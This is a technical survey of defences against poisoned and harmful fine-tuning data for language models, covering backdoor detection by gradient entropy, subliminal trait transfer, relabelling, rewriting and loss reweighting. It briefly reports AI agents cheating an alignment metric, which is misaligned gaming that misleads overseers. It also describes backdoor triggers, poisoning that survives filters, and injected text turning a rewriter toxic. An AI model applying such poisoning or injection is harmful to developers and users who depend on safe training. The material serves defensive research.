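For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient for the trainee's output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. This gradient is a large matrix. Its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest from a portion of the matrix, divides each by their sum to get $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and calculates how evenly they are spread:

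$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

This number, the normalized entropy, is 0 when one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 when all directions contribute equally. With four directions instead of 16, gradient shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. Their explanation is that a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, while a poisoned one must also teach it to connect a trigger to a new output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

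The scores usually form two clusters, and GradSentry sets its threshold in the gap between them. If there is no clear gap, it uses 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor, with 10% of the data poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and none of the backdoors worked after training. Without a defence, they worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. In the worst case on one dataset, only about 54% of the examples GradSentry removed were poisoned, so it dropped nearly 19% of the data to remove the poisoned 10%. The trained model's accuracy on that task didn't suffer.

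One of the backdoors used a writing style as its trigger instead of an odd word or phrase. A defence that deletes unusual words left this backdoor working at least 92% of the time, so the gradients contained information that such a defence misses. But all four attacks taught the model to add the same misleading text with a malicious link, which a guard model reading the responses might have flagged. GradSentry's perfect recall is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on attacks that teach a varied behaviour, or on emergent misalignment.

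#### Choosing a score

| Score | What the developer needs | What it can catch that a text reader may miss | Time per 1,000 examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a trait | A persona vector and the trainee's activations; the full version also needs its own responses | Ordinary-looking text that moves the trainee toward the trait | 57–142 seconds | Unreliable when the data is far from the trait's usual subject |
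| Influence estimate | Gradients, an approximate inverse Hessian and a behaviour to measure | Examples on one subject that change behaviour on another | About 1,160 seconds, plus the Hessian | Cost |
| Gradient entropy | The output layer's gradient for each example | Backdoor examples with an unknown trigger | 20–50 seconds | Tested only on backdoors with one fixed output |

The times for gradient entropy come from a different study and probably different hardware.

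A set of persona vectors covers only the traits that someone thought to include. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight vectors to compare two training corpora that taught the same false facts in different ways. Only sycophancy separated the two corpora on every fact, and the researchers could not tell whether that reflected the misalignment or the way the text was written. They conclude that the method can't flag a corpus whose failure nobody anticipated. A developer could add more traits, but would still have to guess which ones were needed.

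### Harm that lies in the dataset as a whole

Filters judge examples one at a time, but some harm doesn't come from any single example. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can predict harm by reading a dataset. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 failures, such as deception, became more common. Other models then read 100 examples from a dataset and estimated the chance of each failure.

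These forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared gets a higher estimate than one in which it did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, so even a very capable gatekeeper can read a dataset and predict its effects poorly.

A more structured method reached 0.80. One model investigates the dataset and reports its corrupting patterns, and another rates how strongly and broadly those patterns push toward misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how prone the trainee already is to it.

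The evidence that such forecasts make a better filter is weaker. Chen and colleagues used them to remove examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation. On multiple-choice tests, the data filtered this way added the least misalignment for all four models they trained, with one tie. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the model's misalignment score rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error. For now, a developer can use the forecast as a warning about a dataset, but shouldn't rely on it to find the examples responsible.

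The proportion of bad data can also matter more than any single example. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect data. Misaligned answers appeared only when the incorrect share reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%, so even an imperfect filter could help by keeping the share below that level. However, an internal feature linked to a misaligned persona was already active at 5%, when the model's answers still looked normal. A developer who tests only the answers might conclude that the filter had removed the problem when the filter had only made the problem harder to detect.

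#### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass to a student in the same way. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the trait is passed on even when the data contains no references to it. A filter for mentions of owls or for harmful advice therefore has nothing to remove.

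Cloud and colleagues found that this happened only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. One possible reason is that two models that start from the same weights respond to an update in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers may also move toward the teacher in other respects. According to Nature Asia's account of the *Nature* paper, the mechanism is still unclear, and the traits tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

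Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from low-rank adaptation, the low-compute form of fine-tuning described earlier. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains the GPT models in which the effect was reliable. Many fine-tuning services use low-rank adaptation, so a provider would have reason to care about the effect even if the argument is right.

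Clarke and colleagues' number lists are one example of the problem, but other work from 2026 suggests that it extends beyond subliminal learning. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that poisoned data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, even when the teacher and student were different models. They advise developers to also use methods that look inside the model and to audit it after training.

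## Replacing labels and responses with the trusted model's own

Relabelling keeps an example's prompt and replaces only the target, the label or response that the trainee learns to produce. The trainee can then learn how it should handle a prompt that a filter would have dropped. The simplest form corrects a class label, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe". With open-ended text, the trusted model can rewrite only the responses that a gatekeeper flags, or regenerate every response in the dataset. Pretraining documents have no prompts, but the trusted model can rephrase a harmful document as one that teaches about the harm.

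This asks more of the trusted model than filtering does, because the trainee will imitate whatever it writes.

### Correcting labels with a little trusted data

Relabelling grew out of research on classifiers that learn from wrong labels. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) considers a developer who has many unreliable labels and a few that experts have checked. Its method, Gold Loss Correction, uses the checked examples to estimate how often examples of each true class receive each label. It then corrects the loss without changing individual labels.

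Suppose the classes are "safe" and "unsafe", and careless annotators mark 10% of safe texts as unsafe and 40% of unsafe texts as safe. The corruption matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each label:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The developer estimates these numbers by training a classifier on the unreliable labels and running it on the trusted examples. If the classifier gives the trusted unsafe texts an average probability of 0.4 for the label "safe", the bottom row is 0.4 and 0.6.

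The developer then trains a new classifier to predict the true class. During training, the matrix converts its prediction $s$ into a prediction of the annotators' label, $\tilde{s} = C^\top s$. If the new classifier gives a text a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, the predicted probability that the annotators label it "safe" is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the label is "safe", the loss is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80, compared with −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 without the matrix, and the push toward the wrong class falls from 0.9 to 0.1. When the classifier gives an unsafe text a probability of 1 of being unsafe, the predicted rate of "safe" labels is 40%, which matches the annotators' actual rate, so the correct answer gives the lowest average loss.

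The method can even learn from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as they are wrong in a consistent way. Hendrycks and colleagues flipped the labels of film-review sentences at rates from 0% to 100%, with 5% of the data trusted. Averaged over these rates, the error was 24.9% with the correction, 50.2% without it, and 45.4% when the classifier was trained only on the trusted examples.

They also tested distillation, which is closer to what developers now do with language models. It trains a model on the trusted data and mixes that model's predictions into the unreliable labels. If the trusted model is poor, this can produce a higher error than leaving the labels alone. On an image dataset with 100 classes, where only 7% of the labels were correct, distillation with 5% trusted data raised the error from 71.1% to 88.3%. With 25% trusted data, it reduced the error from 56.9% to 39.7%.

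A corruption matrix needs a fixed list of classes, and nobody can list every possible response to a prompt. The method also assumes that the same matrix applies to every example, which is false if an attacker mislabels only texts about one subject. With language models, developers usually have to replace the response itself.

### Rewriting the responses a gatekeeper flags

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chatbots. Its defence, first called TuneShield, prompts a safety-trained Llama-2 model to judge whether it would be safe to continue a conversation, and flags the conversation if the model is more likely to answer "no" than "yes". A Llama-2 model then generates a considerate reply to the same message, which replaces the reply in the flagged conversation.

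The full defence adds direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of training on pairs of better and worse responses. For each flagged conversation, it increases

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{new}})} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{old}})}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the trainee's probability for a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this step, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the trainee may drift from the copy. The trainee thus learns to prefer the new reply to the old one, so the toxic reply becomes useful as a negative example.

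In one test, Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 22,000 conversations, a tenth of which had toxic replies, such as agreeing with abuse or ignoring signs that a user was at risk. The table shows how often the chatbot then gave a toxic reply to a toxic message. The rate was 59.6% without a defence and 13.1% with no toxic training data.

| Gatekeeper | Drop flagged conversations | Replace flagged replies | Replace, then DPO |
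|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Google's Perspective API | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |

The same gatekeeper was far more useful when the replies it flagged were replaced instead of deleted. After filtering, the toxic replies it missed were the only examples left of how to respond to a hostile message. The replacements outnumber these missed replies or at least counteract them, which probably explains why toxicity could fall below that of a chatbot trained on clean data. The classifier that graded the chatbots' replies caught only about 60% of toxic ones, so the true toxicity rates are probably higher, but the undercount affects every column.

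Replacement still needs a gatekeeper that catches a reasonable share of the most common harm. Cheruvu and colleagues lowered the gatekeeper's recall to 15% for one kind of toxic reply at a time. For two of the three kinds, the full defence kept toxicity near or below 13.1%. When they lowered recall for agreement with abuse, the most common kind, 46% of replies were toxic.

#### The same examples, deleted or corrected

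*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two gates on emergent misalignment. The training data contained 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. Epifano picked a quarter of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had a Gemini model write correct answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version.

With the data unchanged, a judge model rated 28.5% of the trainee's coherent answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers left the rate at 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero, while correcting them reduced it to 19.5%. The rate was 26.3% when half the bad answers were deleted and 14.1% when half were corrected. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers also led the trainee to score 12.9 points higher out of 100 on new medical questions than deleting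 them did. Correction again reduced misalignment more than deletion with a Gemma model and with bad financial advice.

Part of the gap comes from the design of the experiment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so when some examples were deleted, the remaining ones came up more often. After deletion, the trainee still saw about 86% as many bad answers as before, compared with 75% after correction. One of Epifano's controls removes this difference by deleting the bad answers and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. It gave a rate of 23.1%, so good medical data accounts for some of the benefit. Correcting the answers to the original questions seems to add more, but that extra benefit was statistically clear in only one of two sets of three training runs.

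The replacement's content appears to matter. When the rewriter reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept their advice, misalignment stayed at 29.6%.

Filtering is weakest when many harmful examples stay in the data, as they did in both studies. If the gatekeeper catches nearly all of them, the replacements have less to counteract, and filtering is simpler and takes less compute.

#### What the attacker can do to the rewriter

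A rewriter has to read prompts that an attacker may have written. Cheruvu and colleagues added text to the prompts to make the rewriter produce toxic replies, and it worked on 10.54% of them. The defence still reduced the chatbot's toxicity from 50.1% to 17.3%, even though these toxic replies served as the chatbot's examples of good responses.

A rewriter's mistakes add new bad text to the dataset, whereas a filter's mistakes keep a bad example or remove a good one. A rewriter with a hidden trait could also pass it on through subliminal learning. Rewording someone else's data doesn't guarantee that hidden traits are removed either, since *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes traits that survive a paraphrase of the whole dataset. The developer should at least check the replacements with a separate guard model before training on them.

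### Regenerating every response

When an honest customer's fine-tuning data erodes safety, correcting flagged examples can't help because there are none to flag. Having the trusted model regenerate every response can help, and the trusted model may be the trainee itself before fine-tuning.

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang et al., 2024) gave Llama-2-7b-chat each instruction with the customer's response as a reference, and asked it to write its own response. The paper then fine-tuned the same model on these rewritten responses. The reference supplies knowledge the model may lack, while the wording stays close to what the model would have written without it. Training on tokens that a model already gives a high probability changes the model less, as the first section explained. In the paper's experiments, the weights did move less as the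 share of rewritten responses grew.

When the customer's data was the Dolly instructions, fine-tuning on the original responses reduced the model's rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 99.8% to 81.7%, while fine-tuning on rewritten responses reduced it to 96.4%. When each request included a jailbreak (text meant to get past the model's refusals), the rate was 88.9% before fine-tuning, 26.5% after fine-tuning on the original responses, and 72.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones.

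Rewriting the responses usually didn't reduce performance on the customer's task. Accuracy on school mathematics was 31.9% with the original responses and 34.4% with the rewritten ones, though on a coding task it fell slightly, from 18.9% to 18.3%. Safety recovered less in the mathematics experiment, rising from 82.1% to 87.1%.

When a rewritten mathematics solution reaches a different final answer from the original, Yang and colleagues keep the original. The same rule would be dangerous in a security gate, because if the trusted model refused to rewrite a harmful example, the original harmful response would stay in the dataset. The provider should drop such examples instead.

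Repeating the process carries another risk. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model repeatedly updated on its own harmless outputs can gradually lose its safety training. A provider that retrains regularly should probably keep using the original aligned model to write the responses, rather than each new version.

Newer methods try to make the frozen copy safer than the trainee. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the trainee writes a response, and a frozen copy given extra safety instructions supplies the target probabilities for each token. The researchers choose the instructions by measuring how often they turn the copy's unsafe responses into safe ones. This method balanced safety and reasoning better than imitating an external teacher, especially in small models.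 But a frozen copy can only pass on what it has already learned. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a frozen copy write safe responses and filters them with a guard model. It notes that the model must already have had safety training and that the results can be only as good as the guard model.

### Rephrasing harmful pretraining text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied relabelling to web text. They scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite those scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the harm. For example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism and lynching to a child. They turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics involved.

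They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, gave them the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems. The models looked about equally safe before the fine-tuning, but afterwards complied with harmful requests at very different rates.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
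| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents plus rephrased ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus ethics articles | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen. Marking harmful passages with a special token, much as Korbak and colleagues did, reduced the rate to about 8%. Because Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one after another, the table can't show how much each would contribute alone. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) finds that such data helps ordinary generation most when it is added at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

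These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. Rephrasing deliberately keeps the facts, so it is the wrong gate for keeping out dangerous biology, but a more plausible one for tendencies such as cruelty, prejudice and readiness to help with harm.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how the facts can cause trouble. They trained small models from scratch in an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. Text counted as unsafe only if it told the reader which drug to use to cause a particular harm, so warnings about side effects did not count. The models could still learn from those warnings which drug would cause a given harm. With the unsafe text filtered out, an attack that wrote the start of the model's answer succeeded 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the model answered 43.2% of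 harmful requests. Rewriting the unsafe text to call the outcome dangerous, instead of removing it, led to higher figures of 43.0% and 62.0%, presumably because the rewritten text still linked the drug to the harm.

That experiment used a fixed template for rewriting, so a capable model might do better by leaving out the dangerous link. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated the problem but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues got a better result by filtering the unsafe text and inserting short safety verdicts throughout the rest, which reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without hurting accuracy.

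### When the trusted model is weaker than the trainee

In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the rewriter was larger than the model being trained. But a developer training its most capable model may have only older or smaller trusted models, whose errors would become part of the training targets.

Burns and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a strong model on labels from a weaker one and tested whether the student could outperform its teacher. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a GPT-4-level model with labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the difference between them. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

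$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student with weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate and the student would reach 90% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5.

The student can do better than its teacher because it doesn't copy every error. Suppose one trusted model mislabels 20% of examples at random, while another mislabels only the 10% whose prompts mention computer security. A student that doesn't memorize individual examples will mostly ignore the random errors, but it can learn the security errors perfectly because they follow a simple rule. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves more generally, for simple models, that a student inherits the errors it can represent, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best. A developer should therefore look for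 patterns in a trusted model's errors as well as count them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that too much training on weak labels leads the student to overfit them. In the linear models that *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses, whatever the teacher fails to represent limits how well the student can perform, however long it trains.

Better training methods may recover much more of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a 4-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. AI agents running on Claude raised it to 0.97 after five more days. But Anthropic also says the agents found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished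 in production, so a developer shouldn't count on a PGR near 1 for its own task.

Replacing whole responses is harder than replacing labels, because the student also learns the teacher's reasoning and style. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that directly imitating a weaker model limits the student's performance and damages abilities it already has. It instead applies the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the student's own starting model. A simpler precaution is to limit how much the weak model writes. If it replaces only the 5% of responses that a gatekeeper flags, the student can still learn from the remaining 95% of the original responses.

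#### Whether safety carries over

A student might learn a task from its teacher without learning to be trustworthy. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Generalizing Trust* (2025) with a 14-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student. They counted a property as carrying over if the student did better on it than the teacher but worse than a student trained on correct labels.

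| Who trained for the property | Fairness | Robustness to unfamiliar text | Robustness to attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A "No" can still include some gain for the student. Training only the teacher for fairness made the student fairer too, but not fairer than the teacher. Privacy was a clearer failure. An attack to extract private text from the training data recovered 14% from the privacy-trained teacher and 44% from its student. Training the student for privacy as well reduced its figure to 26%. Larger models memorize more, and the teacher's privacy training did not cover the new data on which the student learned.

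These models were tiny, and none of the tests measured refusals or deception. The results still suggest that a developer should train the trainee directly for the desired property, for instance by mixing in trusted examples, instead of expecting good labels to transfer it.

There is more direct evidence for refusals. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model from Maini and colleagues' work, to teach 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The students wrote their own responses, and SafeLM supplied target probabilities for each token. After further fine-tuning, attacks succeeded against the two students 11.6% and 11.9% of the time, less often than against models with ordinary safety training. The teaching method made a large difference for a student of SafeLM's size, against which attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time with this method and 15.5% of the time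 when the student had trained on a fixed set of responses instead.

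## Weighting the loss by example or by token

Reweighting keeps the customer's text but changes how strongly the trainee learns from it. The training program multiplies each example's loss by a weight, so an example with a weight of 0.05 contributes a twentieth as much to the gradient as it would with a weight of 1. A filter is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Weights between 0 and 1 help when the guard model is unsure. Suppose it gives one example a 0.45 chance of being safe and a very similar example a 0.55 chance. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 drops the first and keeps the second at full weight, while weighting treats them almost alike. However, every harmful example then keeps some influence on training. A thousand harmful examples with a weight of 0.05 have about as much influence as 50 at full weight, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten to undo the safety training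 of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Learning the weights from trusted examples

Some older methods set an example's weight from its loss alone. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, point out that this leads to contradictory rules. If some labels are wrong, the developer should favour examples with a low loss, because wrong labels are hard to predict. But rare classes are also hard to predict, so a developer who has some in the data should favour examples with a high loss. Ren and colleagues resolve this by using a small set of trusted examples and giving a training example more weight if learning it also lowers the loss on that set.

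It would take far too long to test every possible weighting with a full training run, so their method makes an estimate at each step. It compares each example's gradient with the gradient on the trusted examples, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$u_i = \nabla\ell_{\text{trusted}}\cdot\nabla\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\max(u_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(u_j,0)}$$

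If three examples have results of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The calculation roughly triples the training time.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40% label noise. When the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy and training with learned weights reached 86.9%. Random weights reached 86.1%, so almost all of the gain came simply from varying the weights, which may make wrong labels harder to memorize. When all the wrong labels were for the same class, which is closer to what an attacker might do, random weights reached only 69.5%, while learned weights reached 86.7%.

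Even there, a simpler use of the trusted data did nearly as well. When Ren and colleagues stopped ordinary training early and fine-tuned the model on the same 100 trusted images, it reached 85.2%. A developer who tries a reweighting method should therefore compare it with random weights and with plain training on the trusted examples.

#### Ranking a customer's examples

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, brought this idea to the fine-tuning of language models. They state the problem on two levels:

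$$\min_{\sigma}\ L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\hat\theta_\sigma\big) \quad\text{where } \hat\theta_\sigma \text{ minimizes } \sum_i \sigma_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the weight of customer example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example, and $L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the average loss on the trusted examples. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted customer data, and the outer problem chooses the weights so that this model does well on the trusted data.

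SEAL solves both problems together by training two copies of the aligned model, one on the trusted examples and the weighted customer data, and the other on the weighted customer data alone. An example's weight falls if its loss is higher for the first copy than for the second. Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 2.0 for the first copy and 0.5 for the second. The gap of 1.5 suggests that the answer conflicts with the trusted data, so its weight falls sharply. The weight of a mathematics solution with losses of 0.6 and 0.5 falls only slightly.

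To save memory, Shen and colleagues dropped the second copy in their experiments and assumed its loss would be about zero. The gap then becomes the first copy's loss, so a difficult but harmless example can look like a harmful one. Ren and colleagues wanted to avoid this ambiguity.

SEAL uses the weights only to rank the examples. It keeps a fixed share of them and fine-tunes the trainee on those at full weight, so the last step is a hard filter.

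In the main experiment, the customer's file contained 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept 80% of the file. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on the whole file. For Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on SEAL's selection 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a model trained on a random 80%.

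These conditions suited SEAL because the share it kept almost exactly matched the share of ordinary instructions, and the trusted examples came from the same collection as those instructions. A provider wouldn't know the right share in advance, and its trusted data would probably look less like the customer's. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of the file in tests on another model, choosing examples at random improved safety by 15.2 points, while choosing them with SEAL improved it by 14.2 to 14.5. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for fine-tuning on everything.

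The fixed share also helps explain SEAL's poor results in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*. When SEAL filtered a file of only harmful examples, the 80% it kept were still harmful, and the trained model gave safe responses to 8.27% of AdvBench requests.

#### Using the weights during training

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fixed cutoff. Its Bayesian Data Scheduler infers both the example weights and the trainee's parameters from the customer's data and the trusted data.

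Each step has two parts. The trainee first learns from a batch of trusted examples and a weighted batch of customer examples. The scheduler then adjusts an adjustable score $\omega_i$ for each customer example, in proportion to

$$-\sigma_i\Big(\ell_i-\sum_k \sigma_k\,\ell_k\Big), \qquad \sigma_i=\frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_k e^{\omega_k}}$$

An example's weight rises if its loss is below the weighted average and falls if its loss is above. With three equally weighted examples and losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, the average is 1.5. The first two scores rise, and the third falls twice as far as either rises. The method also adds a little random noise to each step, so that the final weights and parameters approximate a sample from their joint probability distribution given the data.

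This is close to SEAL's memory-saving update, apart from the noise. More importantly, the trainee keeps learning from trusted examples throughout, and the weights apply directly to the trainee's loss.

Hu and colleagues took 1,000 film-review examples, replaced some with harmful ones, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mix. They also used 1,000 trusted examples. With 20% harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave harmful answers to 61.7% of harmful requests. The rate was 25.5% with Booster, the hardening defence described earlier, and 1.3% with the scheduler. With 90% harmful data, the rates were 75.9% with Booster and 1.5% with the scheduler. Accuracy on film reviews stayed around 93% with the scheduler.

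The trusted examples alone don't seem to explain this. Lisa, which alternates between trusted and customer data without weighting the examples, left the rate at 39.1% when 20% of the data was harmful. The scheduler also kept the rate at 1.7% with only 100 trusted examples when 10% of the customer's data was harmful.

The scheduler cannot reject a whole file of harmful examples, because the weights always add up to 1 and it can only move weight from one example to another. Hu and colleagues reported a rate of 1.8% when they tested this case, but they used 5,000 trusted examples, which must have provided most of the protection.

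A provider that handles many files can avoid learning new example weights for each one. Hu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model to predict an example's weight from its text. After training on the film-review file, the model weighted a file of news articles well enough to keep harmful answers at 2.8%.

The scheduler relies on harmful examples having a higher loss than the rest. Their loss was higher even when they came from sources unlike the trusted data, presumably because a model that keeps training on refusals continues to assign a low probability to harmful answers. The number sequences that passed on a preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' experiments would be harder to catch, because nothing in them conflicts with a refusal.

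### Weighting each part of a response

All of these methods give each example a single weight, so they can't separate the useful code in the log-file response from the paragraph on hiding a break-in. STAR-DSS, from *Shape it Up!*, can separate them because it scores a response chunk by chunk. It relies on a guard model, so the provider doesn't need trusted examples.

The guard model reads the prompt and the response up to the end of chunk $k$. The method takes the guard's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", $a_k$ and $b_k$, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

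$$V_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{e^{a_k}+e^{b_k}}$$

A lead of 2.94 for "safe" gives 0.95, and the same lead for "unsafe" gives 0.05. The loss for the response is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k\sum_{t\in\text{chunk }k}\Big[V_k\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big)+(1-V_k)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trainee's probability given the preceding text and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of the original aligned model. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the KL penalty. The main experiments used chunks of five tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$.

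Suppose the trainee gives a typical token in a code chunk a probability of 0.6 and one in a log-deletion chunk 0.05. The usual upward push on a token's logit is one minus its probability, and STAR-DSS multiplies this push by the guard's score for the chunk.

| Chunk | Push in ordinary training | Guard's score | Push with STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Log deletion | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

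In ordinary training, each log-deletion token pushes more than twice as hard as each code token. With STAR-DSS, it pushes an eighth as hard.

A small push could still add up over many passes through the data. Scaling down the loss also does little if the whole file is harmful, because AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, normalizes its steps by the recent size of the gradients. If every gradient is twenty times smaller, the steps stay about the same size. The KL term is therefore essential. It is zero at first, when the trainee and the reference are identical, and grows as the trainee drifts.

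The two terms eventually balance. For a single token to which the reference gives probability $q$ and the trainee gives $p$, the lowest loss comes at the $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{V}{p}=(1-V)\,\lambda\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

With $V = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $q = 0.05$, this gives $p \approx 0.12$. If nothing else in the data affected the log-deletion token, its probability would rise from 5% to about 12% and stop there, however long training lasted.

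#### Results on harmful and mixed data

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian both as the filter and as the source of the chunk scores. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests to which each trained model responded safely. The original model scored 90.19%.

| Method | Only harmful data | Mathematics with 5% harmful data | Mathematics, harmful and trusted data (9:1:1) |
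|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.27% | 4.23% | 89.50% |
| Filtering | 79.23% | 55.19% | 94.23% |
| STAR-DSS | 89.42% | 95.00% | 97.50% |

The result on only harmful data is impressive, but the file contained nothing worth learning, and a provider could have kept the original 90.19% by rejecting the file. The middle column is more useful because it represents a mostly honest customer and a provider without trusted examples. Mathematics accuracy was also slightly higher with STAR-DSS there, at 36.4% compared with 34.7% for filtering. Once the provider added trusted examples, the gain over filtering shrank to about three points, and mathematics accuracy was about the same.

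The researchers ran all the competing methods themselves, using the settings from each method's published code, which did not always suit the new model. One earlier method, Deep Token, penalizes drift mainly on a response's first few tokens. On only harmful data, it scored 51.54% with Llama-3.2-1B but 95.38% with Llama-2-7B, the model its designers had chosen settings for. STAR-DSS still did better on Llama-2-7B, at 99.81%, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison with filtering is more reliable because filtering has few settings to tune.

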